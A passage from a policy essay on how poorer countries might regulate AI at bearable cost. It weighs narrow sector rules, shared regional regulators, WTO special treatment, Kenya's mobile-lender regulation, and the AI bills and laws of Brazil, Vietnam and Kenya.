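Gadoni Canaan reaches a different conclusion than Bhatti. He rejects the idea that his findings are a reason to oppose data protection law, and proposes that Brazil require firms to buy a share of their privacy technology from domestic suppliers. Brazil's oil industry has had such rules since 1999, with required shares between 60% and 85%. He accepts that setting the share too high could raise prices. Brazilian vendors would then gain at the expense of the Brazilian firms that have to comply, and the smallest of those firms would be hurt most.

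### What flexible rules cost

Firms find it hard to plan for rules that a ministry can change quickly. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) describes how India's technology ministry told companies to seek government approval before launching new AI tools, then withdrew the requirement after the industry objected. A small company, less able than a large one to lobby and wait, could have paid a lawyer or postponed a launch because of a rule that was soon dropped.

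Flexible rules can still be effective against big companies. The Tony Blair Institute reports that Nigeria's competition and consumer regulator fined Meta $220 million in July 2024 for taking Nigerian users' data without authorisation. The regulator did this without an AI law, but it based the fine partly on breaches of Nigerian data protection law, and Bhatti counts Nigeria among the countries with GDPR-style rules, which she wants governments to reject.

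Her preferred model for data is the Cross-Border Privacy Rules of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), a voluntary scheme in which companies show that they follow common privacy principles. Of the nine participants she names, only the Philippines was lower-middle-income in the World Bank's July 2025 classification, and none was low-income. Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States also hold EU adequacy decisions, at least for some organisations, so for them the scheme has supplemented access to European data rather than replaced it. The scheme's record so far comes almost entirely from richer countries, though it may also suit Kenya or Bangladesh.

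### Building capacity first

Chowdhury and Das want poorer countries to narrow regulation and prepare for it rather than reject it. They propose four commitments: government databases that can exchange data, one well-funded regulator with real authority, training for civil servants before their agencies use AI, and rules for two or three sectors before rules for the whole economy.

Firms outside the chosen sectors would have no new duties. The regulator would also save money, because it could hire specialists in banking or medicine and leave other subjects for later. If Kenya started with lending and healthcare, a Kenyan vendor of CV-screening software would not yet need a technical file, though job applicants would lack the protection it offers.

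In *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, Nyongesa (2026), a columnist for Kenya's Standard, also wants his country to build first, and points to India's investment in digital skills and infrastructure. The Tony Blair Institute, which has received large donations from Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison, proposes a method rather than a timetable. A government defines what it wants to regulate and why, sets out principles, decides how strict to be, designs its measures and keeps revising them. This could prevent a government from copying duties it does not need, but it requires capable officials, whom many of these governments lack.

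Countries that build capacity before they legislate may never finish preparing, because treasuries seldom pay for inspectors who have no law to enforce. Kenya's data protection office, though short of money, exists because parliament passed a law that required it. Better infrastructure also does not guarantee progress on regulation. Rwanda raised internet penetration from 26% in 2020 to 62% in 2024 without opening its Responsible AI Office.

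Chowdhury and Das accept that harm is already occurring and say that countries should not wait. Starting with a short list of sectors is consistent with that position only if the government chooses them by how much harm people suffer there. Governments will be tempted instead to begin with banking, because it already has a regulator, and to leave policing until last, because the state itself uses the systems.

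### Sharing regulators across a region

Small countries could share the fixed cost of a regulator. Suppose five island states with half a million people each need a core team that costs $600,000 a year. Alone, each would pay $1.20 per inhabitant. If they jointly funded a slightly larger team for $750,000, the cost would fall to 30 cents.

Five Eastern Caribbean states have shared an expert telecommunications body, ECTEL, since 2000. It advises them and recommends decisions, while a national commission in each state issues the licences. A similar body for AI could employ the engineers who test models and leave fines to national authorities and courts.

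Existing regional plans for AI are less ambitious. As the Tony Blair Institute describes it, the African Union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy makes governance one of 15 areas for action. It encourages governments to amend existing laws, use regulatory sandboxes and write risk-based national rules. That could give them common guidance but would not create a shared inspector. Caribbean countries have a policy roadmap from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. Bhatti also supports regional cooperation, modelled on an APEC arrangement that lets privacy authorities ask one another for help with enforcement.

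When countries adopt the same AI law, firms save much less than governments unless the countries also accept one another's decisions. An exporter to ten such countries still has to deal with ten authorities if each requires its own file and registration. If one approval is valid in all ten, the exporter can spread a single fixed cost over ten markets.

Governments are slow to agree on a regional law because each gives up some control. African Union members adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but it took nine years to get the 15 ratifications needed to enter into force. A regional law may also reflect the priorities of the region's largest economy. A rule that Nigerian banks can afford to follow could be too expensive for a start-up in Niger, even with a shared regulator.

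### Asking rich markets to accept foreign evidence

None of these proposals removes the cost of selling to Europe. European authorities would have to change what they demand from foreign firms to do that. In trade law, easier terms for poorer countries are called special and differential treatment. In World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements, the term covers provisions that give developing countries more time, more flexibility or technical help. A group of African, Caribbean, Pacific and least developed countries has long asked for these provisions to be more precise and binding.

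The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade applies the idea to product rules. Article 12 requires members to take account of developing countries' needs when preparing technical regulations, to avoid creating unnecessary obstacles to those countries' exports. Other articles provide for technical assistance. The agreement also encourages all members to accept foreign rules as equivalent and to conclude mutual recognition agreements, under which each side accepts test results or certificates from approved assessors on the other side.

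A dispute over clove cigarettes shows how far these promises bind governments. In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove and gave producers three months to comply. Indonesia, which made most of the clove cigarettes sold there, complained that the US had not taken account of its needs as a developing country. A WTO panel rejected that claim because a government can take account of a country's needs and still decide against it. But the panel agreed with Indonesia that three months was too short, since ministers had decided in 2001 that exporters should normally have at least six months to adapt to a new technical regulation. The WTO's Appellate Body upheld that finding in 2012.

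Indonesia could enforce the specific number but not the general duty to consider poorer exporters. In 2024 WTO members adopted a declaration meant to make special treatment on product standards work better, mainly through more training and committee discussion. If negotiators want similar help for AI exporters, they should ask for fixed periods and named exemptions.

Mutual recognition has mostly benefited rich countries. The EU's agreements on product assessment are with countries such as Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. A country needs trusted laboratories and accreditation bodies before others will recognise its assessments, so countries with the fewest assessors have the least to offer in a negotiation. These countries also have little say in writing the rules. The Tony Blair Institute counts 118 countries that take part in none of seven prominent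 AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

The AI Act allows assessors from outside the EU to do a notified body's work if their country has an agreement with the EU. Such an agreement would help a Kenyan maker of AI-based medical devices, who could pay a local assessor instead of a European one. It would save nothing for a Kenyan company that sells credit scores, because that company already assesses its own product. An exemption from appointing an EU representative, or permission to submit a file written for a Kenyan regulator, would help that company more.

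A longer deadline is easier to grant but worth less. If compliance costs an exporter in Nairobi €10,000 and it borrows at 20%, a two-year delay saves it about €3,000. Technical help could save it more, but taxpayers in the donor country would pay for it. During the delay, a Spanish borrower assessed by a Kenyan system would be less protected than one assessed by a Spanish system. European competitors would reasonably object, since a biased score does the same damage wherever the software was written.

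### People who would pay for lighter duties

The same objection applies with more force inside poorer countries. If a vendor does not test its credit model, applicants who are wrongly refused loans bear the losses from its mistakes. A firm can raise its prices to cover a compliance cost, but a rejected applicant cannot pass on the loss and may never learn that a model made the mistake.

Chowdhury and Das point to harm from biased credit decisions, deepfakes used in violence against women, and facial recognition without legal authority. They report that Indonesia was introducing facial recognition for law enforcement without a legal framework in 2024, the same year its national data centre suffered a major breach. They do not estimate how many people have been harmed, but they note that those most exposed, such as rural women, informal workers and speakers of languages that most AI systems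 handle badly, are also the least likely to use a complaints procedure.

Measuring harm in money makes it look smaller in a poor country. A lost loan of €20 is small beside a €10,000 compliance bill, though it may pay for a market trader's stock for the week. Even when harm is measured in money, testing can prevent enough of it to justify the cost. If testing stopped a lender from wrongly refusing 1% of applicants, and each refusal cost the applicant €20, the harm prevented would equal the €10,000 bill once the lender had scored 50,000 people. A lender that works through a phone app can reach that number with a few staff.

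Kenya has tried light regulation of such lenders. Mobile loan apps grew quickly there while companies that took no deposits needed no licence from the central bank. Some apps copied the contacts from borrowers' phones, and when a payment was late, the lenders called or messaged the borrower's relatives and employer. The industry's low compliance costs therefore came partly at the expense of people who had never dealt with the lenders.

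Parliament gave the Central Bank of Kenya power over these lenders in December 2021. Regulations in March 2022 made a licence compulsory and banned abusive debt collection, including unauthorised messages to a borrower's contacts. The bank had licensed ten of 288 applicants by September 2022, and 126 of more than 700 by June 2025. In 2023 the data protection commissioner fined one lender, Mulla Pride, KSh 2,975,000 (about $20,000) for using contact details obtained from third parties to send threatening messages.

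Supporters of narrower regulation can also cite this case. Kenya addressed the abuse through one sector's regulator and a list of forbidden practices, without a law covering every AI system. Lenders can obey a ban on threatening borrowers' relatives without preparing technical documentation. The licence was a heavier burden than the bans. Fewer than one in five applicants had one after three years, though the totals do not separate unsuitable applicants from those still waiting.

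A ban on abusive messages works because the victims know what happened to them, but a woman whom a biased credit model marks down sees only a refusal. Somebody has to test the model to find the bias, so a government that wants to help small lenders should simplify the forms but keep the testing requirement. If local firms cannot afford the tests, a public or regional laboratory could run them. Taxpayers would then pay for the testing, rather than leaving rejected applicants to bear the harm of untested models.

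### What Brazil, Vietnam and Kenya have chosen

Three countries show how governments are combining these ideas. The World Bank's July 2025 classification put Brazil in the upper-middle-income group and the other two in the lower-middle-income group, so none is low-income.

Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill on 10 December 2024, after almost 200 amendments had been proposed, according to Brasil de Fato (2024). Like the AI Act, the bill sorts systems by risk. Before the vote, senators took social media algorithms off the high-risk list, which helped some of the world's largest companies more than it helped Brazilian start-ups. The bill would also require AI developers to pay rights holders for the works they use, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026).

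The bill is not yet law. In June 2026 the speaker of the Chamber of Deputies said that its text was still being drafted and depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The vote was then postponed until after the elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*), and the bill was still in the Chamber in early November.

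Companies meanwhile have several possible laws to prepare for. A companion bill from the government would set up a national system for regulating AI, according to an opinion article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026). In June a committee also approved a separate consumer bill with a right to human review and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). A large company can follow all three bills, while a small one will probably wait to see what passes.

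Vietnam moved faster, passing a risk-based AI law in December 2025 that took effect on 1 March 2026. Systems already in use have 12 months from that date to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. The grace period spreads the cost for existing firms, but newcomers have to comply from the start.

Kenya's bill is at an earlier stage. It had its first reading in the Senate on 2 April 2026, and Mzalendo, a group that monitors parliament, listed it at the second-reading stage in late August on its page *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026). Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) describes many features that resemble the EU model, including four levels of risk, impact assessments, a public register of high-risk systems and regulatory sandboxes.

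The Kenyan bill is more demanding than the AI Act in several respects. It describes high-risk systems as those used in critical sectors, including agriculture, finance and education, whereas the AI Act lists particular uses within a sector. The bill requires both deployers and providers to assess the effect on human rights, so a private employer that buys a CV-screening tool would have to write an assessment that the EU does not normally require of it. Where AI affects employment, providers must also assess possible job losses and support retraining. This would be difficult for a ten-person vendor, which has little idea how many people its customers will dismiss and lacks the means to retrain them.

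The penalties are hardest on small firms. The maximum fine for most offences is KSh 5 million (about $38,800), whatever the offender's size, and a court can also impose up to two years in prison. That fine is trivial for a multinational but equals a year's sales for a firm with yearly revenue of KSh 5 million. The EU's rule for small firms would cap that firm's fine for most breaches of the high-risk duties at 3% of turnover, or KSh 150,000.

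The bill would also create a new AI commissioner's office, although Kenya's data protection office has received far less money than it says it needs. The Parliament of Kenya digest lists what the new office's budget must cover, from salaries to pensions, but gives no amounts, and it describes firms' duties without estimating their cost. The commissioner could delegate powers to existing regulators, which might save some money.

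Nyongesa fears that the bill would burden start-ups with low-risk products, such as a tool that predicts crop yields. He suggests exempting start-ups with a turnover below KSh 100 million (about $775,000) from full compliance audits. His worry is reasonable, because agriculture is on the bill's list of critical sectors. But the turnover limit would also exempt a mobile lender that made 100,000 loans a year and earned KSh 500 on each, because its turnover would be only KSh 50 million. If the regulations instead limited the high-risk class to particular uses, as the EU does, they could exempt the crop tool while still requiring the lender to be audited.
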